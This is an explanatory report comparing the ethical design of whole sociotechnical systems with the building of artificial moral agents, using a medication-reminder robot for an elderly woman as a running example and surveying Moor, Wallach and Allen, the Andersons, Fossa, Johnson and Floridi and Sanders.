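# Ethical design of sociotechnical systems and the design of artificial moral agents

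## What a sociotechnical system is and what an artificial moral agent is

Automated machines drive metro trains, carry hospital supplies, flag suspected benefit fraud and remind people to take their tablets. People who want such machines to behave well can take two approaches. One is to design the whole arrangement in which the machine works, including the hardware, the staff, the rules, the alarms and the right to complain. Engineers and philosophers of technology call this arrangement a sociotechnical system. The other is to design the machine itself to recognise what is morally at stake in a situation and act differently because of it. Such a machine is an artificial moral agent, and machine ethics is the field that studies whether and how to build one. The two approaches share many terms, such as "agent", "value", "autonomy" and "norm", so readers can easily mistake a proposal about one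 for a proposal about the other.

### Sociotechnical systems

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, define a system as a set of connected elements that serve a shared goal. A country's banks form a system, and so does a single bank branch. A system is sociotechnical if it also depends on people and social arrangements to work. Following earlier philosophers of technology, Kudina and van de Poel list three building blocks: technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. An institution here is a social rule, such as a statute or a habit, that enables or limits what people do with one another, rather than an organisation such as a hospital or a court. New systems often need new institutions, which can include user manuals and insurance policies.

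Van de Poel argues that AI adds two more building blocks, artificial agents and technical norms, because AI can act on its own, interact with its surroundings and adapt to them. Older systems also learn, but only through the people in them. Artificial agents adjust their own behaviour in response to what they take in, and technical norms regulate those agents much as institutions regulate people. (Kudina and van de Poel call these norms "technical rules".) A person can read a rule, misread it or decide to break it, but a program can follow a rule only once someone has turned it into code. A rule against disturbing a patient after ten at night may therefore have to be both an instruction to the night nurse and a line in the robot's software. Van de Poel's artificial agents have no intentions, and including them as building blocks does not make them moral agents.

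Kudina and van de Poel's main example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. On their account, fairness depends partly on the algorithm and partly on everything around it. Engineers can test the algorithm against a measure of fairness, but several measures exist and they conflict, so someone first has to ask which kind of unfairness is a risk in this setting and who is most exposed to it. Other questions then remain that inspecting the code would not answer, such as whether a civil servant may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about not accusing innocent people, and whether a citizen can object, send in more evidence, or appeal to somebody independent.

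### Artificial moral agents

Computer ethics traditionally deals with what people do with computers, while machine ethics deals with how the machines themselves behave. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson) and *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) both make this distinction. Allen and colleagues want artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, and they put off the question of whether a machine could be a genuine one. They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead regardless. In this report, too, calling a machine an artificial moral agent does not imply that it is conscious or responsible.

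Machines can be "ethical" in weaker and stronger senses. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, separates them as follows:

- An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, typically about safety or security. A cash machine checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often caps the daily withdrawal.
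- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor, writing in 2009, still called such robots futuristic. An everyday picture of one comes from an article in Scientific American, in which an imaginary care-home robot gives the television remote to one resident and explains to another that this is fair, because she saw her own programme the day before.
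- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). A normal adult human being is the standard case.

Moor recommends that research aim for explicit ethical agents, since they act from ethical principles and not merely in line with them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, however, Moor (2007) allows that one machine can be of several kinds at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory in their programming, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that Moor never defines a moral agent. They add that one can dispute whether an aircraft's autopilot, their example of an implicit ethical agent, is an agent at all.

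The Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen use a coarser division, between operational and functional morality. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach calls a machine's morality operational when its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and fix the right responses in advance. Its morality is functional when they can't, and the machine has to process moral considerations itself in choosing what to do. Wallach adds in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the machine need not evaluate these considerations the way people do. Operational morality corresponds roughly to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit ones.

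*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) describes a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. Asaro does not use Wallach's terms, but the example can illustrate both operational and functional morality. If the robot serves patients first come, first served, its morality is operational. If a drug runs short in an epidemic and the robot has to compare one patient's need with another's, its morality is closer to functional. Asaro notes, however, that the hospital could write its own policy for shortages and have engineers build it in. The robot would then enforce the hospital's moral decisions, and a long calculation would not by itself show that the robot had assessed anything.

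### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

According to Yale Scientific, Wallach places technologies on two scales, ethical sensitivity and autonomy. Ethical sensitivity refers to the inputs a device can use in making decisions, and autonomy refers to what it has the power to do. A hammer has no autonomy, while a thermostat has a little because it can turn on a furnace. Machine autonomy in this sense is the ability to operate without continuous human direction, and engineers can increase it by degrees.

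Moral philosophers also use the word "autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself by reasons, and they usually base human responsibility on this capacity. It is possible to have either kind of autonomy without the other. A driverless train has plenty of machine autonomy, yet Allen and colleagues described the driverless trains of 2006 as "ethically oblivious". A bedridden woman who depends on carers for every meal may still have full moral autonomy.

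Even careful writers switch between the two senses of "autonomous". Allen and colleagues set aside the question of whether machines can be "genuinely autonomous", but a page later they say that machines must be "self-governing", meaning that they can assess whether their options are ethically acceptable. This requires more than running unattended but less than moral autonomy. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the phrase "autonomous moral agent", partly because "autonomous" means different things in the different systems they reviewed.

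### One robot, two design briefs

A standard example in this literature is a robot that reminds an elderly person at home to take medicine. A survey on Robohub presents a version in which a woman called Annie refuses her medication, and the robot has to weigh its duty of care against her privacy and autonomy. Respondents say which robot actions they would permit for various health consequences. Autonomy here means Annie's moral autonomy, her standing to decide for herself, which is different from the machine autonomy that lets the robot be alone with her when she refuses.

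Suppose that a home-care service wants to put such a robot in Annie's flat. A brief for the whole arrangement might run like this:

Every client has a named nurse, and a second nurse covers nights. Before installation the nurse explains what the robot records and whom it can contact. Annie accepts or refuses each item, and can change her mind by telephone. A pharmacist marks the drugs that are dangerous to miss. If Annie refuses one of those, the robot alerts the nurse on duty, who rings Annie within thirty minutes and decides whether to visit. If no nurse responds in that time, the alert goes to the emergency desk. For any other drug the robot logs the refusal and leaves her alone, and the nurse reads the log every week. The nurse calls Annie's daughter only if Annie has agreed. Annie and her family can complain to an office outside the service, which has the power to change the alarm rules.

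This example contains all five of van de Poel's building blocks. The telephone is an artefact, the nurses and Annie are human agents, the thirty-minute limit is an institution, the robot is an artificial agent, and the coded instruction that sends the alert is a technical norm, which the robot follows without weighing any considerations itself.

A brief for the robot as an artificial moral agent would read differently:

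The robot tracks whether a dose is due, whether Annie has refused it, how often it has reminded her today, and what the drug is for. It can wait, remind her again, warn her of the risk, or notify the nurse. For each action, it estimates how much harm the action would prevent, how much good it would do her, and how far it would override her wish to be left alone. It chooses the least intrusive action unless the likely harm is serious enough to justify a more intrusive one. It must also handle combinations that nobody listed, such as Annie refusing a dose because the last tablet made her sick. It can report which consideration decided its choice.

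Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, have built similar robots. They report in Scientific American that one robot used an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient about a medication. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a version that worked both in simulation and on a physical robot.

Slides by the Andersons (hosted by Internet2, 2017) show how the mechanism works. The robot registers facts such as "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". Each of six possible actions then gets a score on seven duties, including honouring commitments, staying ready for use, preventing harm, doing the patient good and respecting her autonomy. The score is positive if the action serves the duty and negative if it goes against it. In the case on the slides, reminding the patient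 scores +1 for honouring commitments, while every other action scores −1. Warning her scores −1 on respect for autonomy, and notifying someone scores −2. No action affects the harm score. The robot applies its principle and chooses the reminder.

Adding up the scores would not have selected this action, because reminding the patient, recharging the battery and looking for another task all total −1. The moral choice therefore depends on the principle that ranks one pattern of scores above another. If Annie had refused a heart drug, the harm scores would presumably no longer be zero, and the principle would have to determine how much prevented harm justifies a two-point intrusion on her autonomy. People chose the duties, and the robot applies the ranking to its situation. Moor's "matter of degree" seems right for cases like this, where the robot's behavior could be called either moral assessment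 or a very elaborate fixed response.

The two briefs compare as follows.

| | Brief for the care arrangement | Brief for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| What people design | Staffing, consent, alarm rules, complaints | What the robot registers, its duties, and the principle that ranks its options |
| Who does the moral reasoning | Annie, the nurses, the pharmacist, the complaints office | The robot, within duties that people chose |
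| What counts as success | Annie keeps her say, and someone comes when she is in danger | The robot chooses what a good carer could defend |
| How failure comes to light | Unanswered alerts, the weekly log, complaints | Tests against human judgement, and scrutiny of the robot's reasons |

Reading the service's log reveals failures that testing the robot's choices doesn't, and vice versa. A nurse who reads the log may discover that an alert went unanswered for three hours. A tester may discover that the robot pesters Annie about vitamins as persistently as about her heart drug, even though the service's alarm records look perfect.

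Moor suggests testing the robot either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify them. He expects justifications to be more convincing evidence, because people often disagree about the right answer. He also treats whether a robot is competent to make a decision and whether anyone should let it as separate questions. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably still be right to want to choose it herself. So even if a reminder robot passed every test, the care service and Annie would still have to settle which decisions it may take.

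### Asaro's three questions

Asaro observed in 2006 that "ethics in robotics" can refer to the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, or the ethics of how people treat robots. The brief for Annie's robot concerns built-in ethics. The brief for the care arrangement mostly concerns designers and users, including the pharmacist and the complaints office. Neither brief covers how Annie may treat the robot, such as whether it would be wrong for her to shout at it or unplug it. Moor thinks that a robot short of full ethical agency would have no rights, and that its owners could repair or reprogram it as they saw fit.

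Asaro wants a single framework for all three. He regards them as aspects of one issue, how moral responsibility is distributed among people and robots, and he thinks that handling it requires looking at the whole system of humans and machines. His framework allows for moral agents within that system because he treats moral agency as a continuum. Children are in the middle of it, since they cannot sign contracts and adults do not hold them fully responsible. He describes several stages for machines. A robot has "moral significance" if its decisions carry moral weight, even if it makes them by rolling dice. It has "moral intelligence" once people build an ethical system into it, and "dynamic moral intelligence" if it can learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency, which includes rights and responsibilities, comes after all of these. On that scale, the robot in the care-arrangement brief has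 moral significance, and the robot that weighs Annie's health against her wishes has moral intelligence.

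## The case for machines that respond to moral value

Building a robot that can weigh Annie's health against her wishes is much harder than writing an alarm rule for her nurse, so people who want to build one need a reason to take the trouble. The reason they give most often is the spread of automation. Machines already act for people with nobody watching, and some of what they do matters morally. Allen, Wallach and the consultant Iva Smit made this case in 2006, and Wallach and Allen expanded it in their book *Moral Machines*. The case has no settled name, but "the argument from increasing automation" is a convenient label. It runs as follows:

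1. Machines decide more and more, with less and less supervision.
2. Some of their decisions affect things of moral value, in ways that designers can't foresee and that people can't correct in time.
3. A machine that is blind to moral considerations will therefore sometimes do serious harm.
4. Serious possible harm calls for protection before anyone has proved that the harm is likely.
5. So engineers should start building machines that respond to moral value.

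### Trains, credit cards and power plants

The 2006 paper opens with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch where it will kill one. Allen and colleagues thought that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face a similar choice, and that this would become more likely as rail networks grew more complex. If a train had information that five railway workers were on one track and a child was on the other, they asked, would people want it to take this into account?

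Cases in which a train must kill one person or another are rare, so a more ordinary example in the paper is probably more useful. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had automatically flagged his account because a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home looked suspicious. Allen phoned the company and explained the situation to a person, who removed the flag. The paper concedes that being refused fuel is a minor moral matter, but asks how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. The story illustrates step 1 well, because a computer turned a customer away without consulting anyone, but it illustrates step 2 poorly, because one phone call fixed the problem.

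The paper supports step 2 mainly by pointing to how companies build software. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, and different firms and teams supply its parts, so there may be no single person or group that understands how the whole will respond to a new combination of inputs. In a December 2008 talk, Wallach (2010) gave this as the reason to begin thinking about moral decisions by machines "right now". He wanted engineers to extend their existing safety efforts to systems that make explicit ethical decisions, at first in very limited areas.

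For step 3, Allen and colleagues compare an autonomous system with a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, although its designers may be at fault. An autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be equally blameless, but in a complex machine this blamelessness "provides insufficient protection for those who might be harmed". To minimize harm, the system has to register the harm its actions might cause and choose between actions accordingly. The argument is about protecting people and has little to do with finding a new party to blame.

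In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) call the software of their day "ethically blind", meaning that its decision-making involved no explicit moral reasoning. As an example of a decision made too fast for people to correct, they give the 2003 blackout in the United States, when software agents and control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures, "leaving almost no time for human intervention" (quoted in Peter Danielson's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

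Danielson doubted that the example proves as much as Wallach and Allen's argument requires. They use the word "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software agents, which covers the control systems of a power grid as well as programs that roam the web collecting personal data. A grid's control system has to react at once, but a company that collects data has plenty of time to put a person in charge, and Danielson sees no excuse for not doing so. If he is right, step 2 covers fewer machines than Wallach and Allen suggest, because it applies only to those that are both hard to predict and too fast to supervise.

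The blackout is also better evidence about speed than about moral blindness. A plant controller that gave weight to hospital patients and people stuck in lifts might still have had to shut the plant down.

### The locked car

*The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen's essay in the New York Times, gives a better example of moral blindness. Allen points out that a car that can find its way through city traffic can also detect that it has been standing outside a bar for hours, and could then ask the driver to prove that he is sober. A carmaker could instead fit a breathalyser between the key and the ignition, which a sceptic might say makes artificial morality unnecessary. Allen replies that the breathalyser has only operational morality. An engineer has decided that nobody above a certain blood alcohol level may start the car. The device can't distinguish a driver who just wants to get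 home from one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs urgent medical attention.

Allen instead proposes a car that estimates the risk of an accident from current traffic and actuarial tables. The driver could override the lock, and the car would record the override in a "black box" like an aircraft's, as evidence that a person had taken responsibility. He admits that the estimate only postpones the question of how to weigh a possible crash against a sick child.

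This is a strong case for step 3 because the harm would come from a sensible rule working as its designers intended. It is less clearly a case for a machine that settles moral questions, because in Allen's version the driver still makes the hard choice, while the car takes more of the situation into account and keeps a record. The manual override and the black box are as much a part of the system around the car as of the car itself. Allen seems content with this. He reports that critics accused him and Wallach of concentrating on the machines and neglecting "the whole context in which machines operate", and he ends his essay by placing morally sensitive machines inside well-designed systems of people and machines.

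The essay also gives examples of step 1. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 200,000 miles in California and Nevada. The company estimated that a human co-pilot had to step in about once every 1,000 miles, and its goal was once every million. Military planners had begun to say "man on the loop" instead of "man in the loop" because overseers had less and less direct control over drones and ground robots. Both are examples of machine autonomy, which Allen calls autonomy "in the engineer's sense".

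### Protection before proof

An ordinary cost-benefit case for moral machines would require estimates of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it a morally sensitive machine would prevent. Nobody had those estimates in 2006. Step 4 lets the argument proceed without them, which makes it a precautionary claim. Similarly, a town council can justify paying for a flood wall before the river has ever reached the houses if it believes that a flood is possible and would be serious, even if it doesn't know when one will come.

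Advocates seldom state step 4 as a principle, but their wording implies it. Allen and colleagues say that "optimism doesn't come for free" and that people can't simply hope for the best. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warn that neglecting the ethical side of what machines do "could have serious repercussions". Wallach and Allen put the urgency most directly, saying that it is "already necessary" to start building functional morality even if full moral agency is a long way off (quoted in TerminalAwareness's wiki entry *Machine Ethics* on the Alignment Forum). Starting early makes sense if the research is slow, because a field that waits for a disaster to prove the danger will have nothing ready when it happens.

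Allen and colleagues feared harm from machines that do what people built them to do, in circumstances that nobody had considered. They thought the benefits of autonomous machines would probably outweigh the costs, and they treated robots that enslave or exterminate humanity as science fiction.

The claim also doesn't imply that machines are or will be responsible persons. In his 2008 talk, Wallach read a passage from the book that compares artificial moral agents with chess computers. A chess computer can win a tournament but never gets credit for it, and an artificial moral agent might likewise succeed although nobody could hold it responsible.

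Precaution alone doesn't determine which protection to choose. Wallach argues that either engineers build moral faculties into autonomous systems, or society must stop those systems from spreading into ever more activities, including weapons and service robots. Allen and colleagues say that if artificial moral agents turn out to have clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more in what computers decide.

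They prefer to build because they don't believe anyone can hold automation back. Autonomous systems are coming "whether we like it or not", in the words of the 2006 paper. In his essay, Allen allows that prohibition might work in some areas, perhaps through arms control for robots, but he doubts it could keep increasingly autonomous machines out of homes, eldercare and public spaces. Step 1 therefore helps explain where the danger comes from and also rules out the simplest remedy. A reader who thinks governments could restrain automation might accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5.

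In a National Humanities Center forum about the essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that Allen had misdescribed the task. Dancy thought that people want machines that respond well to complex and novel situations, and that following moral principles is not the main point. In his view, slight differences between situations can change what is appropriate in ways that no set of rules captures. He had "absolutely no idea" how to design a machine that follows moral principles in the right way, and advised against trying. Allen agreed with much of this, and said that he regarded principles such as maximising welfare as rules of thumb. But he wanted a much more detailed case about the risks of building something limited before he would give up the attempt. This puts the burden of proof on those who oppose building such machines, whereas precautionary arguments usually put it on those who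 want to introduce a new technology.

Allen and colleagues say that one advantage of artificial moral agents is that their capacity for moral decisions will allow companies to use machines in settings that might otherwise be too risky. This may well be true, and it would give industry a reason to pay for the research. But this advantage fits badly with precaution, because the protective measure would speed up the trend it was meant to protect people from, much as better brakes can encourage faster driving.

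### The forecast of a catastrophe

Wallach and Allen predicted in *Moral Machines* that "within the next few years" there would be "a catastrophic incident brought about by a computer system" that made a decision independently of human oversight. Beavers quotes the prediction in his review of the book for *Philosophy Now*. The systems that concern Wallach and Allen include those that regulate the power grid, monitor financial transactions, make medical diagnoses and fight on the battlefield.

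The book came out at the end of 2008. In May 2010, American share prices collapsed in what traders now call the Flash Crash. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe* describes it as the most significant incident involving high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell faster than people can react. The Dow Jones index fell more than 1,000 points, about 9 percent, in roughly five minutes, and about $1 trillion in market value disappeared for a few minutes. The index regained about 600 points within 20 minutes.

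In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018), the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with no input from its human backup driver.

Neither event matches the forecast exactly. The Flash Crash was fast, large and soon enough to count as "the next few years", but more than half of the fall reversed almost at once. The Uber car killed someone, but nearly a decade had passed, one road death is not what most people mean by a catastrophe, and the company had put a person in the car to supervise it. (That the person supplied no input for 19 minutes does support the general worry about nominal supervision.)

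It also isn't obvious that either machine failed because it lacked moral sensitivity. Designers can decide in advance that a car should brake for pedestrians and that trading should halt when prices collapse. These events therefore support steps 1 and 2, on the growth and speed of unsupervised decisions, better than step 3, that moral blindness causes the harm. The argument can still hold, since a precautionary claim doesn't depend on a forecast coming true. But the forecast gave the book much of its urgency, and the record described here doesn't justify moral machines in particular.

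### Fossa's argument from delegation

The philosopher Fabio Fossa reaches a similar conclusion without predicting any harm. His argument appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight authors answer objections by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins. The two critics had distinguished a machine that is merely in a morally charged situation from one to which people have delegated a moral role. Their example was Corti, a program that assesses emergency calls and estimates the chance that the caller is having a heart attack. Although Corti is used in life-and-death situations, a human operator decides what to do and so keeps the moral role.

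Fossa accepts that Corti has no moral role, but thinks this is only because Corti isn't autonomous and supports a task that people carry out. He argues that automating a task creates no need for a moral machine if the task calls for no moral agency when a person does it. When a task does call for moral agency, however, anyone who hands it to an autonomous machine necessarily hands over a moral role too. If an emergency service replaced its operators entirely with a program, that program would need to behave in a way that a good operator would find morally satisfactory.

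He then considers how designers might avoid this result. They could program the machine to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation, but such a machine would not be autonomous, and fewer people would want it. For self-driving cars he lists three options:

- Society forbids research on the cars and keeps them off the market.
- Companies build cars with no moral sensitivity at all.
- Companies build morally sensitive cars.

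Handing control back to the passenger is not on the list because the car is meant to free people from driving and may have to react faster than a person can. Fossa prefers the third option, though he admits that translating agreed values into code is "far from trivial and perhaps impossible". He also agrees that people always make the initial decision to automate a task, but he thinks it naive to expect them to make it on purely moral grounds.

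Fossa says that cars with no moral sensitivity could still be safe, because moral constraints differ from safety constraints. He objects that they would leave part of the driver's job undone. A human driver who sees a passenger becoming distressed may pull over even though nobody is in danger. A car that replaces the driver will not do this unless someone has thought to design it that way.

The weak point of the delegation argument is the word "role". Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight authors, describes care robots that follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". These are implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, because the ethics is built into their design, so they could take over some of a carer's moral role without making any moral assessments. Fossa's argument does show that somebody has to deal with the moral side of a task before a machine takes it over. Whether the designers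 can do this in advance, or the machine has to do it on the spot, depends on how many of the situations the designers can list beforehand. The delegation argument therefore supports functional morality only in combination with step 2.

Rosas expects that the lists will eventually not be enough. He thinks robots will have to make their own moral decisions once they can learn about any kind of fact and move around freely. He suspects that a robot meant to make patients feel cared for might need some moral reasoning sooner, to balance their treatment against their feelings. Erica Neely, also a philosopher, makes the same point about general-purpose machines. These would end up in all sorts of situations, some morally important, and it would be impractical for a person to intervene in every one.

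### Better care as a reason

Several of the same authors want moral machines for reasons other than preventing disaster. Poulsen and colleagues repeatedly mention the shortage of human carers. Adam Poulsen argues that good care depends on decisions made on the spot for a particular person, so a robot that ignores a patient's values will give worse care even if it is safe. He imagines an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over steering and speed, giving the user more independence. If the user is about to hit something, the chair locks the controls and drives itself again. He reports that people in an earlier study with 102 participants found a care robot that adapts to its user's values acceptable and usable.

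Michael and Susan Anderson also reject the idea that ethics is only about avoiding harm. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over, hurting him slightly, to stop him from running in front of a car. The Andersons would still keep a human in the loop in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics. They want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders, and they are glad that robots lack the qualities that would make them responsible.

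The roboticist Alan Winfield is the most doubtful of the eight. In 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, and he did not think they would inevitably leave the laboratory. He values the research as a scientific test of whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all. If such machines became practical, he would want a public consultation first and stricter regulation than for ordinary robots.

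### From moral machines to value alignment

Recent writing in robotics still opens with step 1, and cites algorithmic governance alongside self-driving cars and care robots. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Wallach restated step 2 as a contrast between closed contexts, where operational morality is enough, and open ones, which require functional morality. He conceded that "not very much" had happened in developing artificial moral agents for years after the book.

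Wallach thinks that the AI researchers now working on "value alignment" took up much the same project under another name. He credits the term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who at first proposed that machines could learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach recalls that Russell had no idea what he meant when he said this sounded like a "bottom-up" approach to machine morality, in which a machine learns from examples instead of starting from a moral theory.

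Advocates have also had to respond to Delphi, a language model that did attempt moral judgement. Its developers made it public on allenai.org, where it returned a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay" on any situation a user typed in. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a podcast with Wallach, Allen says that Delphi labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide as acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. Allen blames the purely bottom-up design. He and Wallach had long argued that a worthwhile system must combine learning from examples with explicit moral principles.

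Delphi shows that step 5 carries a risk of its own, since users may trust a machine's moral verdicts far more than they should. It doesn't refute the argument from increasing automation, which doesn't depend on the first attempts succeeding. The remedy Allen discusses at most length concerns the people around the machine. He wants someone with the right expertise at every stage, from the first idea through design, coding and marketing to daily use. He suggests, for example, that Tesla owners should train in a simulator, as pilots do, to learn where the car's software is likely to fail.

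## The case for keeping moral agency with people

Most advocates of moral machines, including Wallach and the Andersons, avoid saying that a machine could be responsible for what it does. Some philosophers go further, arguing that machines matter morally but only people are moral agents, and that calling a machine a moral agent draws attention away from the people who built and installed it. Much of their writing responds to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), in which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a machine could be a moral agent without having a mind.

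### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

Philosophers usually ask whether a machine has beliefs, feelings or free will before they ask whether it is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders skip the first question and study what they call "mind-less morality". They think that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which someone describes it, meaning the set of features that the describer chooses to observe. At a given level, an agent has three properties:

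- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus. (This is a kind of machine autonomy, not moral autonomy.)
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Suppose that Annie's reminder robot adjusts to her reactions. Annie sees it answer when she speaks, come into the kitchen unprompted at eight o'clock, and stop reminding her during the news after she has snapped at it for a fortnight. At her level of abstraction, the robot has all three properties. An engineer who can read the software finds a fixed procedure that lowers the reminder rate after each rebuke. Annie thought the robot's rules had changed, but only its state had changed, under the same rule. At the engineer's level of abstraction, the robot isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent.

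To get from agency to morality, Floridi and Sanders add a threshold. In Annie's case, the threshold might be that the robot alerts a nurse within five minutes whenever she refuses her heart drug. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it, so a single alert after six minutes would make the robot evil. Floridi and Sanders don't mean "evil" as blame, because they separate an agent's morality from its responsibility. Floridi develops the same theory in a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, where an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible. "Accountable" here means roughly that the agent is the source of a good or bad action, not that it owes anybody an explanation.

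Floridi and Sanders's proposal would let people discuss the morality of software, animals and organisations without first settling which of them have minds. They acknowledge that its main drawback is a larger class of moral agents. The theory still has critics and defenders, and Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) revisit it for today's AI in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

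Kenneth Himma denies that morality and responsibility can be separated in this way. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he argues that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for meeting them, and he uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalents. If he is right, a moral agent with no responsibility is a contradiction. Floridi and Sanders could reply that they are proposing a new concept, so a definition of the old one doesn't refute them. The dispute would then be about what the new concept helps people notice and what it leads them to overlook.

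### Johnson's five conditions

The traditional concept of agency also gives machines more credit than one might expect. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a paper from 2006, lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
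3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, meaning a being that others can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. A computer is a physical thing, so it behaves outwardly when it makes a sound, rearranges the pixels on a screen or changes another machine, which satisfies condition 2. Changes inside the computer cause this behaviour, which satisfies condition 3. All of a computer's states are physical, but Johnson doesn't think this makes the line between its inside and outside arbitrary, because brain states are physical too and people draw the line in roughly the same place for computers as for human beings. Computers easily meet conditions 4 and 5. For example, a signal that switches off a life-support machine has an effect, and the effect falls on somebody.

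Computers fail the first condition. Most of the debate has been about whether a computer's internal states could be mental states, but Johnson puts more weight on the intending to act. She imagines that John has certain beliefs and desires about Mary, picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack has the same beliefs and desires, and a gun within reach, but doesn't shoot. John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't, a difference Johnson traces to their freedom. A computer may have something that resembles a belief or a desire, but it has no freedom from which an intending could arise.

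Some computers aren't fully deterministic, and a neural network can learn to behave in ways its programmers don't understand, so one could object that such machines may be free in the relevant sense. Johnson replies that people and computers are physically different, and that nobody can know whether a network's unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters morally.

This answer supports a weaker conclusion than the one Johnson draws. If nobody can know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles human freedom, then calling the machine a moral agent is unjustified, but so is ruling out that it could ever be one. Johnson nevertheless concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Her argument also depends on the view that human choice is non-deterministic and, as she admits, somewhat mysterious. Many philosophers think that a person can act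 freely in a fully deterministic world if she acts on her own reasons. A reader who agrees with them needs another basis for saying that John is free and the machine isn't.

### Why computers are still moral entities

Johnson also rejects the opposite view, that computers are neutral tools and that morality concerns only their users. Moral philosophers have traditionally grouped machines with rocks and rivers, since all of them behave mechanically. She thinks this overlooks an important difference, which is that people design machines to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and could have designed them differently. In her terms, a machine has "intentionality", which comes from its designer and stays in the machine after the designer's work is finished. A search engine, for example, is built to turn a query into results, although no programmer specified the result for each possible query.

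When somebody uses a computer, three kinds of intentionality contribute to what happens: the designer's, the machine's and the user's. Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child who steps on it many years later. No one else was near the mine, and no one wanted to kill that child. Johnson argues that the explosion still differs from a rockfall, because designers made the mine so that any sufficient pressure would set it off, and soldiers chose the field. The mine isn't a moral agent, but it is far from neutral, and she calls such things "moral entities".

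Her harder example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. It learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this doesn't change who is acting, because the program learns the way somebody programmed it to. If the designer and the user can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's computers, and their ignorance is part of what they are responsible for.

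The distinction means that the design of Annie's robot is open to moral criticism even when nobody has misused the robot. If it interrupts her every ten minutes about vitamins, the service can't excuse itself by saying that a robot is only a tool or that the robot made a bad decision.

The difference between a moral entity and a moral agent is smaller than the title of Johnson's paper suggests. *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, which she wrote with Thomas Powers, compares computers to agents who do a job on somebody else's behalf. An earlier conference paper by the same pair went further and called artefacts moral agents, but left responsibility with the people who designed them. They used the term because they wanted people to notice how much the design of things affects the moral character of the world. Johnson's account of how a machine contributes to an action barely changes between these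 papers, but her opinion of whether the word "agent" helps does.

### What a description leaves out

By 2008 Johnson thought the word did harm. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, criticise Floridi and Sanders for relying on levels of abstraction to settle the matter. Anyone can choose a level at which a machine looks like an independent agent, but the choice shows only that such a description is possible. Johnson and Miller also point out that Floridi and Sanders would need a level at which it is clear what being moral consists of. A threshold on observable features doesn't make that clear. Somebody decided that five minutes was soon enough to alert Annie's nurse, and neither Annie nor anyone testing the robot can observe that person's reasons.

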